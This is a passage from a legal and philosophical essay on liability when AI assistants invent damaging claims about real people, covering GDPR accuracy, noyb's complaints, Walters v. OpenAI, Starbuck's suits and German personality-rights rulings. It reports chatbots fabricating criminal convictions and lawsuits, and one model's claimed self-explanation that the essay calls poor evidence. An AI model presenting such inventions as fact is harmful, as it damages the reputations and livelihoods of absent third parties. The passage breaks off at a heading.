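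Even where the law recognizes false light, the tort fits hallucinations poorly. A company knows that its model sometimes invents facts, but that doesn't mean it knows a particular statement about the teacher is false. The tort is a much better fit for a user who asks for a fake report of her arrest and posts it as news, because he knows the arrest never happened.

### Accuracy under the GDPR

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers both true and false information, even if the information is never made public. It applies to organisations that "process" personal data, which includes storing data and passing them on. The organisation that decides why and how to process the data is the "controller" and bears most of the duties. The Court of Justice of the European Union interprets personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person, including opinions,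 so a single answer to a single user can qualify.

The accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The controller must take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that are inaccurate for the purposes for which it processes them, and it must be able to prove that it complies. People can demand that the controller correct inaccurate data about them (rectification). They can also demand erasure, even of accurate data, if the controller no longer needs the data or had no lawful ground to process them. The right to erasure has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression.

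The words "for the purposes" could matter for fiction. A wrong birthday is inaccurate in a biography, but a comic story about a spy does not aim to record the teacher's career, so it makes little sense to call it an inaccurate record. In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, published in October 2026, the privacy specialists Per Meyerdierks and Marek Steffen Jansen go further, arguing that whether a hallucination counts as personal data at all depends on whether it appears factual or fictional. The law would then cover the invented theft conviction but not the spy story, and whether it covered a given sentence could depend heavily on how the assistant presented it.

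The GDPR also exempts purely personal or household activity by individuals. A man who keeps his friends' birthdays in a notebook has no duties under it. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the Court of Justice refused the exemption to a Swedish church volunteer whose web page mentioned, among other things, that a colleague had injured her foot, because the page made the information available to an indefinite number of people. A user who asks an assistant for advice about a friend may therefore be exempt until he posts the answer. According to the GDPR's preamble, the law still applies to those who provide the means for household processing, as the company does.

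### The noyb complaints

The Austrian privacy group noyb has twice invoked the accuracy principle against OpenAI. In April 2024 it complained that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. He was Max Schrems, noyb's founder, as he confirmed to Fortune (*Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations*, 2024). According to the complaint, OpenAI told him it could neither correct the date nor stop ChatGPT from producing a wrong one, and did not say where the date came from.

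The difficulty is partly technical. A language model has no field for Schrems's birthday that a clerk can correct, as a conventional database does. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could block answers about Schrems, but only by blocking true information about him as well. The public loses little when such a filter covers a private person like the teacher. It is a much worse solution for a politician, whose record people need to discuss, and for anyone who shares the blocked name.

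The second complaint concerned Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who asked ChatGPT who he was. The Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* (2025) reported that ChatGPT told him a court had convicted him of murdering two of his sons and trying to kill the third, and had sentenced him to 21 years in prison. None of this had happened, but the answer also contained details that resembled his real life. Holmen saw the error only because he asked about himself. The *Complaint* (2025), which noyb filed with the Norwegian data protection authority on March 20, 2025, alleges a breach of the accuracy principle and asks the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model to eliminate inaccurate results.

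Neither case has produced a published decision on that principle. Both went to Ireland's Data Protection Commission because OpenAI's main European establishment is in Ireland. noyb's record of the Schrems complaint, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, shows that the commission passed the case to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. The record listed the case as pending in late 2025. The commission had taken the lead in Holmen's case by June 2025, and noyb still listed it as pending in November 2026, twenty months after filing.

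Complaints can also end without resolving the legal question. The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2026) describes another complaint against OpenAI, originally lodged in the Netherlands, which the complainant withdrew after a settlement. A settlement may satisfy the complainant, but it doesn't show others what the accuracy principle requires of a language model.

### Russmedia and false sensitive data

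The clearest European ruling on false information about a private person did not involve AI. On August 1, 2018, an unidentified person placed an advertisement on a Romanian online marketplace that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services. The advertisement included her telephone number and real photographs of her. Russmedia, which owned the marketplace, removed it within an hour of her request, but other websites had already copied it. A Romanian court awarded her €7,000, but a higher court ruled for the company, reasoning that it merely hosted what its users wrote.

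The Court of Justice of the European Union took a stricter view in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025). It held that Russmedia was a controller together with the advertiser because Russmedia published the data for its own commercial purposes and influenced how they spread. Before publishing an advertisement that contains sensitive data, such as data about someone's sex life, a marketplace must check whether the advertiser is the person the data describe. If the advertiser is someone else, the marketplace must refuse to publish unless the person described has given explicit consent or another legal exception applies.

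The Court held that data about a person's sex life remain sensitive even when they are "untrue and harmful", so Russmedia could not argue that a false claim about the woman's sex life fell outside that category. It also held that controllers must be able to show that the data are accurate. The advertisement disclosed the woman's telephone number and falsely said she was offering sex, and the Court did not need separate rules for the disclosure and the fabrication.

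It is less clear how much of this applies to an assistant. Woods (2025), in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity*, notes that the judgment depends on its facts, especially the presence of sensitive data, but thinks it could extend to intimate images shared without consent. Tech Policy Press' *Seven Arguments for Limiting Russmedia's Reach in European Courts* considers confining the ruling to particularly harmful or sensitive content, but finds little support for its proposed limits in the Court's reasoning.

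One reason to treat an AI company more leniently than Russmedia is that a chat answer usually goes to one person, whereas the Court stressed that any internet user could see and copy the advertisement. A reason to treat it more strictly is that its own model produces the answer, while Russmedia did not write the advertisement. The Court also required marketplaces to build in checks when they design the service if they know, or ought to know, that users generally post sensitive data. An AI company knows that some users will ask for sexual pictures of real people, so by the same reasoning it should prepare for such requests before it releases the product.

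European law also restricts the disclosure of true information about people. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-199/24* (2026), a man convicted by a Swedish court in 2011 asked a company to remove him from its paid database of criminal judgments. Swedish law protected the database as free expression and left him only a claim for defamation. The Court held that merely selling online access to convictions is not, in principle, journalism, which involves verifying facts and editing them or at least following an editorial policy. It also held that a country may not replace a person's remedies under the GDPR with defamation proceedings.

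In the United States, by contrast, the American Law Institute notes that plaintiffs have been unable to recover damages for publicity given to facts in public records since *Cox Broadcasting v. Cohn* (1975). If the teacher really had an old theft conviction, an assistant that found it in court records would raise a serious legal problem in Europe and probably none under American privacy torts. A company that offers one model in both places has to decide which rule the model should follow.

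### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a more general way to decide such cases in her article *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and her book *Privacy in Context* (2010). She argues that privacy does not depend on secrecy, because people constantly share private facts and object when those facts travel in a way that breaks the norms of the setting in which they shared them. She describes each flow of information by five elements: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information, and the terms on which it passes, which she calls the transmission principle.

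Suppose the teacher gives her sister the hospital letter and asks her to tell the school office when she will be away. The sister has an assistant write the message. The sister is the sender, the office is the recipient, the teacher is the subject, and the type of information is dates of absence. The terms are that the teacher asked her sister to pass on the dates. This flow is acceptable, but small changes can make it unacceptable.

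| Change to the message | Element that changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It also names the illness | Type | Improper, unless the school needs to know or the teacher agreed |
| It goes to all the pupils' parents | Recipient | Probably improper, since they need to know only who will teach the class |
| The teacher had asked her sister to tell nobody yet | Terms | Improper, although the message contains only dates |

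The approach explains why a fact can remain private after somebody has put it online. A neighbour knows the teacher's address, the school's website gives her working hours, and a running club posts her weekly route. An agent that combines these facts for a stranger creates a new flow, with a new recipient and a more dangerous type of information. Section 652D would probably not cover this case because only one person receives the profile. Researchers have since used the five elements to build tests for language models.

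One weakness of the theory is that it starts from existing norms, which can be bad. For example, a town may think it normal to warn parents that a teacher is gay. Nissenbaum answers that whether a practice breaches or follows norms settles the matter only provisionally. One must then ask whose interests the practice serves, which moral and political values it affects, and whether it supports the purposes of the setting, such as education or medicine. This is reasonable, but it brings back the moral disagreements that an appeal to norms was supposed to reduce.

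Other cases may have no settled norm. People have long-standing expectations about what a friend may tell a doctor, but few about what a friend may tell a chatbot. Settings also overlap. If the sister works at the same school, she may have learned of the illness as a relative and now be writing as a colleague.

A model also has access to only part of the flow. The conversation shows the type of information and usually the subject, but the model has to rely on the user's word for who he is, how he got the letter and who will read the summary. A dishonest father can say he is the teacher's brother. The theory identifies which facts would matter but provides no way to check them.

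Finally, contextual integrity applies less well to invented information, because an invented diagnosis did not flow from a doctor or anybody else. One can still apply the norms for medical information to it, as the Court of Justice applied the rules for sensitive data to a false sexual claim. Those norms explain why the father should not circulate the diagnosis. But the teacher would also object that she is not ill, and none of the five elements covers that objection.

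### A rule for models

Under the rule that best fits this body of thought, a model should pass on information about an absent third party only if the recipient could properly receive that type of information, from that source and on those terms. The model should not reveal information just because it is true or can be found by a search. It should require a stronger reason to reveal information about health, sex or criminal convictions. A person's public role can be such a reason, but only for facts relevant to that role.

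Under this rule, the assistant often has to leave something out. It can send the school the dates without the diagnosis, and it can summarise the letter for someone who plausibly says he is arranging the teacher's care. If he then asks for a version to send to the other parents, the assistant should reconsider because the recipient has changed. It should not give the teacher's address to a stranger who asks for it.

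This rule is no less strict about false claims presented as fact. If a stranger asks about the teacher's criminal record, the model should not guess, because a correct guess would expose her and a wrong one would mislead him. But the rule gives poor guidance, or none, on the comic spy story. The story reveals no private fact, and a model that took literally Warren and Brandeis's right against being depicted "at all" might refuse a harmless joke between friends.

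## Defamation law and false statements

If an assistant tells a stranger that the teacher has a theft conviction, her first objection will be that she has none. Defamation law starts from the same objection. A true statement is almost never defamatory, however private or damaging, so the law treats disclosure and fabrication very differently.

### What a plaintiff must show

Details vary among the American states, but a plaintiff generally has to show that the defendant made a false statement of fact about her, communicated it to someone else, was at fault, and harmed her. The statement must also tend to damage her reputation, so getting her birthday wrong does not count.

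Anyone could check the theft conviction against court records, and the claim clearly concerns the teacher. Defamation requires only one recipient, but it must be someone other than the teacher. Arve Hjalmar Holmen discovered his invented murder conviction by asking ChatGPT about himself, so in an American court he would have had to show that somebody else had also received the answer.

Some states presume harm from especially damaging accusations, and an accusation of crime is the traditional example. Judge Adams (2026), in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, notes that Delaware has such a rule and Tennessee does not. In Tennessee, though, evidence of humiliation or emotional distress is enough to show harm, even if the plaintiff lost no money.

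### Public figures, private persons and fault

How much fault a plaintiff has to prove depends on who she is. In 1960 the *New York Times* printed an advertisement supporting Martin Luther King that contained small errors about the police in Montgomery, Alabama. L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner in charge of the police, won $500,000 from a local jury. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the US Supreme Court overturned the award. It reasoned that people who argue about government will inevitably make some mistakes, and would keep quiet if every mistake could ruin them. A public official must therefore prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, not that the defendant acted out of spite. The Court later extended this rule to other public figures.

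*Gertz v. Welch* (1974) concerned a Chicago lawyer, Elmer Gertz, who represented the family of a young man killed by a policeman. A far-right magazine called Gertz a communist and falsely implied that he had a criminal record. The Court held that states may let a private person recover damages by proving a lesser degree of fault, such as negligence, as long as they require some fault. It reasoned that private people have not sought public attention and have less opportunity to answer a falsehood in the press. Both reasons apply strongly to the teacher, who cannot answer a claim she has never seen.

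Either standard is hard to apply to a model. A newspaper editor usually reads an accusation before printing it, but nobody at an AI company reads a hallucination before the user does. Adams explains that when the defendant is an organisation, the plaintiff must prove that the individuals responsible for the publication acted with actual malice. A large team builds and manages a model, and few of its members will have heard of the plaintiff.

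Negligence is easier to prove because it concerns how carefully the company built and tested its product. Developers can train models to withhold many of their guesses, so the teacher could argue that the company was careless if it did not. The company would answer that even a careful developer's model makes some mistakes.

### Satire, opinion and novels

Many of the invented depictions that users request are not defamatory because nobody would take them as claims of fact. In 1983 the pornographic magazine *Hustler* printed a mock advertisement in which Jerry Falwell, a well-known preacher, described having drunken sex with his mother in an outhouse. Small print at the bottom identified it as a parody. A jury rejected Falwell's libel claim because it found that no reasonable reader would believe the ad, but awarded him damages for emotional distress. In *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme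 Court unanimously reversed the award. It held that public figures who sue for emotional distress over a publication must prove that it contains a false statement of fact made with actual malice. It also doubted that a jury could separate "outrageous" satire from the harsh political cartoons that Americans have long tolerated.

The holding covers only public figures and officials, so a private person such as the teacher might still sue for emotional distress over the sexual story in request 6. She would have to prove that the conduct was extreme and that the person responsible meant to distress her or was reckless about it. Defamation law would not help her if readers could see that the story was invented.

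Calling a statement an opinion does not necessarily protect it from a defamation claim. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), a newspaper columnist had implied that a school wrestling coach lied under oath about a brawl at a match. The Supreme Court refused to exempt opinions as a class, because "in my opinion he is a liar" still implies facts that a court can test. An assistant that writes "I believe she was once convicted of theft" makes much the same accusation as one that writes "She was once convicted of theft." The Court still protected statements that nobody could reasonably interpret as stating actual facts, which covers exaggeration and most jokes.

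A book can be defamatory even if it is labelled a novel. In *Bindrim v. Mitchell* (1979), a California appeals court considered a novel by Gwen Davis Mitchell, who had attended nude group therapy sessions run by the psychologist Paul Bindrim. Her fictional therapist had a different name, profession and appearance, but he ran similar sessions and behaved far more crudely than Bindrim. The court upheld a verdict for Bindrim because people who knew his work could recognise him and might believe that he had acted as the character did. A dissenting judge objected that this reasoning makes a novel libellous simply for being fiction. A novelist always knows that her scenes did not happen, so a public figure who can show that readers recognised him has little trouble proving actual malice.

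The danger raised in the dissent is real, but the decision makes sense if we focus on what readers would believe. Readers of the comic spy story will not conclude that the teacher works for a foreign government, even though the story uses her real name. But readers might believe a realistic story in which she drinks before lessons, even if the user changes her name and calls the story fiction. A model therefore has to consider how plausible the invented conduct is, as well as whether the text is labeled as fiction.

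### Walters v. OpenAI

In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist for the website AmmoLand.com, asked ChatGPT about a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. A case note by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), reports that ChatGPT falsely stated that Mark Walters, a nationally syndicated radio host, had been accused of embezzling from the group. Lambert notes in *Defamation in the AI Age* that Walters was not a party to the suit. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) describes the case as apparently the first lawsuit over defamation by a chatbot.

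Judge Tracie Cason refused to dismiss the case in January 2024 (Brown and Hummel, 2024, *Judge Denies Motion to Dismiss AI Defamation Suit*). In May 2025, after the parties had gathered evidence, she ruled for OpenAI. Her main reason, quoted by the law professor Eric Goldman in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as stating "actual facts". Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up, he had seen repeated warnings, and the lawsuit he had asked about was more recent than ChatGPT's training data. He also knew within 90 minutes that the accusation was a hallucination.

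Cason also found no fault on OpenAI's part. Walters's lawyer argued that a prudent man would not release a system that makes up random falsehoods about people. Cason answered that a publisher is not negligent merely because it knows it can make a mistake, according to the ABA Journal. She cited an OpenAI expert's opinion that the company led its industry in trying to reduce errors. On actual malice, she found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this answer would probably be false.

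Her reasoning on negligence is the least convincing part of the decision. Even the most careful company in an industry could be negligent if the whole industry released models that guessed too freely. Her reasoning about the reader is stronger, but it applies to few other cases. Riehl was an experienced user who could check the answer against the lawsuit. An employer who asks about the teacher and receives a confident answer about a theft conviction has no such document to check, and may choose another candidate.

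### Wolf River Electric v. Google

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has much better evidence of harm. According to its complaint, *LTL LED, LLC v. Google LLC* (2025), employees discovered in September 2024 that Google's AI Overview, a generated summary above the ordinary search results, stated that Minnesota's attorney general was suing the company for deceiving customers. The attorney general had sued other solar businesses, but not Wolf River.

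The overview cited four sources. Two were about the real lawsuit and never mentioned Wolf River, according to the company. The others were a newspaper article about hidden solar fees and a customer's review, and neither reported a suit against Wolf River. The overview had apparently combined true information about several businesses into a false claim about one of them. When people typed in the company's name, Google also suggested adding "lawsuit", which led them to the false overview.

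The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025) reported that customers cancelled contracts with Wolf River and that the company's attempts to use Google's correction tools failed. One customer gave up a contract worth $150,000 even after Wolf River's chief executive told him the statements were false. In a letter to Google, the company put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million.

In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to a Minnesota state court because Google had missed the deadline for moving it to federal court. The judge did not decide whether Google was liable. In *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), the law professor Eugene Volokh considers the case considerably stronger than earlier ones. Wolf River is apparently not a public figure, so it should not have to prove actual malice, and it can point to particular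 lost sales. A private individual would also have less to prove about fault than Walters did, but would rarely have such clear evidence of loss, because employers and landlords seldom explain their rejections.

### Starbuck's suits against Meta and Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta in 2025. He said its assistant had falsely placed him at the 2021 US Capitol riot, accused him of Holocaust denial and claimed he had pleaded guilty to a crime. Meta then blocked his name, but he told Fortune that this did not work, because the assistant still mentioned him in news stories and users could ask follow-up questions. According to *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on*, Meta settled in August 2025 and hired him as an adviser on political bias, so no court ruled on his claims.

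His suit against Google, filed in October 2025, has gone further. It lists 22 answers from August to October 2025, including invented accusations of rape, an invented conviction for assault, and a false claim that he pleaded guilty after shooting a man in the leg. Starbuck had complained publicly about Google's assistant in December 2023, and Google's legal department received two letters from him before the first of these answers. He says two people approached him about false claims they had read. He also says Google's AI told him that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users, and that Google had engineered it to damage people whose politics its executives disliked.

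On July 24, 2026, Adams refused to dismiss the case. At this stage, Delaware requires only that a claim be possible, and Adams had to assume Starbuck's allegations were true. She therefore accepted, for now, that the AI might understand its own design and have described it correctly, though she called the theory "sensational". Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, also puts "sensational" in quotation marks.

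The supposed confession is poor evidence, because a model that invents convictions can also invent user counts and motives, and it has no obvious access to records of how many people received a given answer. Starbuck's letters matter more. If they identified particular falsehoods, reached the people who could stop them, and led to no action, those people may have known that Google was spreading false claims. Nobody has yet shown the court what the letters contain. A person warned that the model invents riots would not know that it would later invent a shooting, so it also matters how specific the letters were.

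Adams declined to follow the Georgia decision. She noted that Delaware does not require proof that a recipient believed the statement, and that Cason had ruled only after seeing evidence about the warnings and the reader. The disclaimers may still help Google later in the case, when the court knows who saw them and what they said.

### Rulings in Germany and a suit in Canada

Two German courts have ruled against AI companies more quickly, partly because the plaintiffs asked for orders to stop a statement rather than for damages. German law allows such orders without proof of fault, so the courts did not have to look for a person at fault behind the model.

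On August 6, 2025, xAI's assistant Grok told a German user on X that Campact, a campaigning association, was among the organisations that relied heavily on state money. Campact denied receiving any. That September, Hamburg's regional court issued a preliminary injunction against xAI, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach (LG Hamburg, 2025). Because the claim was damaging in its context, xAI had the burden of supporting it, but offered nothing. The court held that xAI had adopted the statement by presenting it on Grok's account. Grok had also described its statements as based on facts, which gave users more reason to believe them.

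The regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), dealt more fully with AI-generated search summaries in a decision of May 28. When someone typed the name of a publisher's online shop, Google suggested adding the German word for "scam". The AI Overview that followed began with "Yes" and linked two related publishing companies to dubious firms they had no connection with. One source it cited was a law firm's warning about a different business.

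Google argued that it was merely a search engine, and that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that the overview contained claims found in none of the linked pages, so these were Google's own statements. Being able to disprove a statement by further research does not normally excuse the person who made it. The court compared the overview to a newspaper's front page, which many people read without turning to the article inside. It added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

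The publishers had complained on February 2. Google replied that it could not handle complaints sent to the address they had used and referred them to an online form. A similar summary appeared on February 10, and on February 24 Google asked for more information. The court noted that Google could have compared the summary with its source pages even without contacting their authors, but had not.

The judges still allowed the claim that the publishers worked with a certain debt collector, because it was not damaging enough to make Google prove it and the publishers had not shown that it was false. Google disagrees with the ruling and plans to appeal, according to TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims*, which cites Reuters. Both German decisions are interim orders by lower courts, so higher courts may disagree.

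The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has also sued Google. OECD's *Canadian Musician Sues Google Over AI-Generated Defamation* (2026) reports that an AI search summary falsely identified him as a sex offender, which caused a concert to be cancelled. According to Search Engine Journal, the summary no longer appears.

### Volokh's argument

Volokh anticipated most of these disputes in *Large Libel Models?* (2023). He argued that AI companies could be liable for defamation because users reasonably take a model's answers as claims of fact, especially when the model invents quotations and attributes them to real newspapers. In his view, a general disclaimer should not prevent liability, since someone who passes on a rumour can be liable even if he admits it may be wrong.

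Walters made the same point in a court paper, calling OpenAI the "high-tech equivalent of the neighborhood gossip" (quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*, 2025). The Georgia court gave the warnings more weight than Volokh would. Goldman observes that if such warnings are always sufficient, lawsuits of this kind are pointless. The Munich court's view is more persuasive for ordinary users, because a warning that appears under true and false answers alike does not help them decide which to believe. A specific warning, such as "I found no source for this", is more useful, but a model that can give one should usually leave the accusation out.

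Volokh offered separate solutions for public figures and private people. A public figure could tell the company about a particular falsehood. If the company then failed to take reasonable steps to block it, the company could no longer claim that it did not know. A private person could also argue that the company had designed its model negligently, for example by not checking that quotations were real.

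Notifying a company of a false claim solves much of the problem of locating fault, because particular employees then know about the claim. Starbuck's case against Google may show whether this works in practice. But notice does little for the absent third party, who has to discover the falsehood before she can report it. By then, several people may have read it. Even after she reports it, the model can repeat the accusation in different words or make a new one.

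Other scholars accepted that the companies should not be immune but doubted that defamation law was the right tool. Nina Brown, in *Bots Behaving Badly* (2023), proposed treating defamatory output as a product defect, which would let courts examine the model's design without having to prove anyone's state of mind. This approach fits hallucinations well, but courts would still have to decide how many false accusations a reasonably safe product may produce.

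In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023), Peter Henderson, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Mark Lemley found many obstacles to holding AI companies liable and warned courts to consider which technical choices their rulings would encourage. For example, a company may choose not to test its model for false accusations if testing would give it the knowledge that liability requires. Courts could reduce this danger by treating careful testing as evidence against negligence, as Cason in effect did.

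### Section 230

American websites are usually not liable for what their users post. Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, bars courts from treating a provider or user of an online service as the publisher of information someone else provided. The protection does not cover a company's own content. The statute defines the provider of information as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing it.

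A search engine that shows an extract from a libellous page is therefore protected, but a model that adds an accusation not found on any page has a much weaker claim to protection, because nobody else provided it. Volokh took this view in 2023. The Munich court made a similar distinction under European law when it refused to treat Google as a mere host of other people's content.

The opposing argument is that a model only recombines text that other people wrote, in response to a user's request. This is most plausible when a summary accurately repeats a false claim from a single website, and least plausible in a case like Wolf River's, where the sources were apparently accurate and the error entered when the system combined them. Output that merges, rewords and adds to its sources often falls between these cases, and the statute gives no clear rule for it.

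In *Bouck*, a case relevant to AI-generated advertising, a court allowed claims to proceed on the theory that a platform's generative tools can make it a "creator" of unlawful content. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cautions that the ruling came before any findings of fact and does not bind other courts. When Google asked the Delaware court to dismiss Starbuck's case, it did not rely on Section 230 and assumed, for that request, that an AI's output can be defamatory.

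### The company's liability and the user's

All these lawsuits concern hallucinations. An invention that the user requested raises different problems because the user knows it is false and decides who else will see it. The following table shows how American defamation law would probably apply to the teacher's claims.

| What happens | Claim against the company | Claim against the user |
|---|---|---|
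| The model invents a conviction in reply to an honest question, and only the user reads it | Possible, if the company was negligent | None, since the user has told nobody |
| The user believes the answer and repeats it to the school | Possible, with better evidence of harm | Possible, if the user was careless |
| The user asks for a fake report of her arrest and posts it as news | Weak, since the company's only reader knew it was false | Strong |
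| The user asks for an obvious satire and posts it | Very weak | Very weak |

Companies also try to assign this responsibility to users by contract. OpenAI's terms in 2023 required users to verify drafts and to "take ultimate responsibility for the content being published", according to a court filing that Law360 reproduces. Such terms may help the company in a dispute with the user, but they do not bind the teacher, who never agreed to them.

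An article by AEI (2025), an American think tank, defends a similar division for hallucinations. If a journalist repeats a chatbot's false accusation in a newspaper story, the victim has a better chance suing the newspaper than suing the AI company, which the article considers sound policy. A newspaper can check a claim before printing it, but many false answers never reach a newspaper. If a landlord reads one and quietly rejects the teacher's application, the teacher has no second publisher to sue.

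When a user asks a model to write a fake arrest report, the law rightly blames the user most, because he intends to deceive people and no employee of the company knows about the request. But the model is unusually well placed to prevent the harm, because the request makes clear that the arrest never happened. A company that trained its model only to avoid lawsuits would have little reason to make it decline.

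### What defamation law implies for models

A rule for models should therefore follow the purpose of defamation law more closely than its liability rules. Under such a rule, a model should not present a damaging claim about an identifiable person as fact unless it has good grounds for the claim. Nor should it help a user pass off a damaging invention as fact.

Like the privacy rule, this one forbids a model to guess when a stranger asks about the teacher's criminal record. The model must not write that she "may have" a conviction either, because the stranger will remember the accusation. If a search finds something, the model has to check that the page is about the right person and supports the claim. Google's summary of Wolf River was apparently produced without these checks. The model should also distinguish an allegation from a conviction.

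The special protection for speech about public figures needs some adjustment for AI models. The Supreme Court tolerates careless mistakes about politicians because people who fear lawsuits might say nothing. That is a good reason for a model to discuss a minister's record freely and report well-sourced accusations against her. But it doesn't justify guessing, because a company can train the model to leave out unsupported claims without making it refuse the whole subject.

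When a user asks for an invented story about a real person, the model should consider what the intended readers would believe. It can write the comic spy story and satire about politicians. If the user wants a realistic report of the teacher's arrest to circulate as news, the model should decline or offer a version that readers would recognise as a joke. A disclaimer in the chat is not enough, because the user can copy the report without it. If the user wants a serious story about a teacher who steals, the model can suggest an invented name and school.

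The rule does not protect secrets that are true. The teacher's address and diagnosis are accurate, so defamation law gives a model no reason to withhold them, even from a man under a court order to stay away from her. The rule also permits the sexual story if readers can tell it is fiction, and a naked picture of her if "fake" is written clearly across it.

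## Dignity, personality rights and invented depictions

The teacher has good reason to object if a fake naked picture of her circulates, even if it has "fake" written across it and so reveals no secret about her and deceives no one. People who defend her objection usually appeal to dignity, meaning a standing that others must respect whatever they know or believe about her. Rules about dignity are harder to write than rules about secrecy or truth because people disagree about what respect requires. German courts have nevertheless decided cases about dignity for more than half a century, and American legislators have recently written part of the idea into criminal law.

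### Bloustein and Whitman

Prosser thought his four privacy torts protected different interests, such as reputation and peace of mind. The law professor Edward Bloustein replied in *Privacy as an aspect of human dignity* (1964) that all four protect what Warren and Brandeis had called the "inviolate personality". By this he meant a person's independence and integrity, including her ability to decide how to live.

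Prosser thought that damages for intrusion compensated the victim for mental distress, so it puzzled him that courts also awarded damages to people who had suffered no serious distress. According to *The internet revolution and Jewish law*, a collection edited by Walter Jacob, this did not puzzle Bloustein, because he saw the wrong as an affront to dignity, which meant the victim did not have to prove that it made her ill. He argued similarly that a company that prints a stranger's portrait on its packaging wrongs her by making her serve its business, even if the picture is accurate and flattering.

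Bloustein's principle explains how a depiction can wrong someone even if it involves no lies and reveals no secrets. But almost anything unwelcome can be called an affront, so the principle does not settle which depictions are wrong.

In *The Two Western Cultures of Privacy*, Whitman (2004) argued that Europeans and Americans mean different things by privacy. Continental European law mainly protects dignity, especially a person's control over her public image. American law mainly protects liberty, especially the home against the state. Whitman described the European history as "leveling up" because the law gradually extended to ordinary people a respect that only the upper classes used to enjoy. On this view, ordinary people have as strong a claim to control their public image as aristocrats do.

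The contrast has exceptions on both sides. Warren, Brandeis and Bloustein, for example, were all Americans. But the contrast helps explain why the most developed law on invented depictions is German.

### Soraya and invented quotations

After the Second World War, German courts derived a "general right of personality" from the new constitution's guarantees of human dignity and the free development of one's personality. The right covers a person's private life, honour, image and words. It has no fixed list of contents, so courts have defined it case by case.

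In April 1961 a German weekly known for society gossip ran a front-page interview with Princess Soraya, the former wife of the Shah of Iran, about her private life. A freelance journalist had made up the whole conversation, and the magazine had not checked whether it took place. Three months later the magazine printed a short statement from her saying that the interview had never happened. She sued, and the courts awarded her 15,000 marks.

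The award was controversial because the German Civil Code allowed money for non-financial harm only where a statute provided for it, and no statute did so for injuries to personality. Judges had already departed from this rule in 1958 for a well-known horseman whose picture had appeared without his permission in an advertisement for a sexual stimulant. They limited such awards to substantial injuries and seriously culpable conduct, and wanted to make it expensive for businesses to exploit people in this way. In *BVerfGE 34, 269* (1973), the Soraya decision, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld the award, reasoning that judges may give effect to constitutional values that statutes do not adequately express.

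Readers of the Soraya interview were deceived, so a law against deception could also have helped her. But like the magazine article about the Hill family, the interview injured someone without accusing her of anything. The Federal Constitutional Court's later *Judgment of the First Senate of 3 June 1980* (1980) made this point more clearly. A conservative party had given its speakers a model speech claiming that Erhard Eppler, a Social Democratic politician, had said he wanted to test how much strain the economy could take. Eppler denied saying this. The remark would not have disgraced him, but the Court held that false quotations can violate a person's right to a "self-defined social image", and that judges must consider how the person sees himself rather than how others see him.

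Eppler still lost because he could not prove he had never made the remark. The Court thought this burden fair because his opponents had to specify when, how and to whom he had made it, which gave him something to refute. An AI company could rarely give those details for a quotation its model had invented, so the teacher would be in a better position than Eppler.

The Federal Constitutional Court applied similar reasoning in two other cases. Its *Böll-decision* (1980) held that freedom of opinion does not protect inaccurate quotations, or a critic's interpretation presented as a quotation. Its *Order of the First Senate of 10 November 1998* extended the right of personality to protect people from being falsely described as members of a group, if membership would matter to their public image. An assistant that falsely says the teacher belongs to a particular church could therefore wrong her,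 even if her neighbours think well of that church.

### Mephisto

Novels are a harder test because readers expect them to contain invention. Klaus Mann left Germany in 1933 and published *Mephisto* in Amsterdam in 1936. Its main character, Hendrik Höfgen, is an actor who betrays his political beliefs to make a career under the Nazis. Mann modelled him on Gustaf Gründgens, a famous actor who had briefly been married to Mann's sister. A West German publisher announced an edition in August 1963. Gründgens died that October, and his adopted son went to court to stop the book.

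The son complained that the novel combined recognisable facts with hurtful fictions. A 1965 edition carried Mann's note that the characters were "types, not portraits", but the courts banned the book anyway. In *BVerfGE 30, 173* (1971), the Constitutional Court's judges agreed that artistic freedom must be weighed against human dignity. One consideration was whether the artist had made the character independent of the original. If the character was still a portrait, the outcome depended on how far it departed from the model and how badly the "falsification" damaged the person's reputation or memory. The judges split evenly on whether the lower courts had struck the right balance, so the ban stood.

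This is an uncomfortable precedent for anyone who wants rules based on dignity. Mann, writing in exile, had satirised people who served a dictatorship, and he said he had chosen Gründgens mainly because he knew him. A court that protects such a man's dignity can also make it harder to criticise what he did.

### Esra and the sliding test

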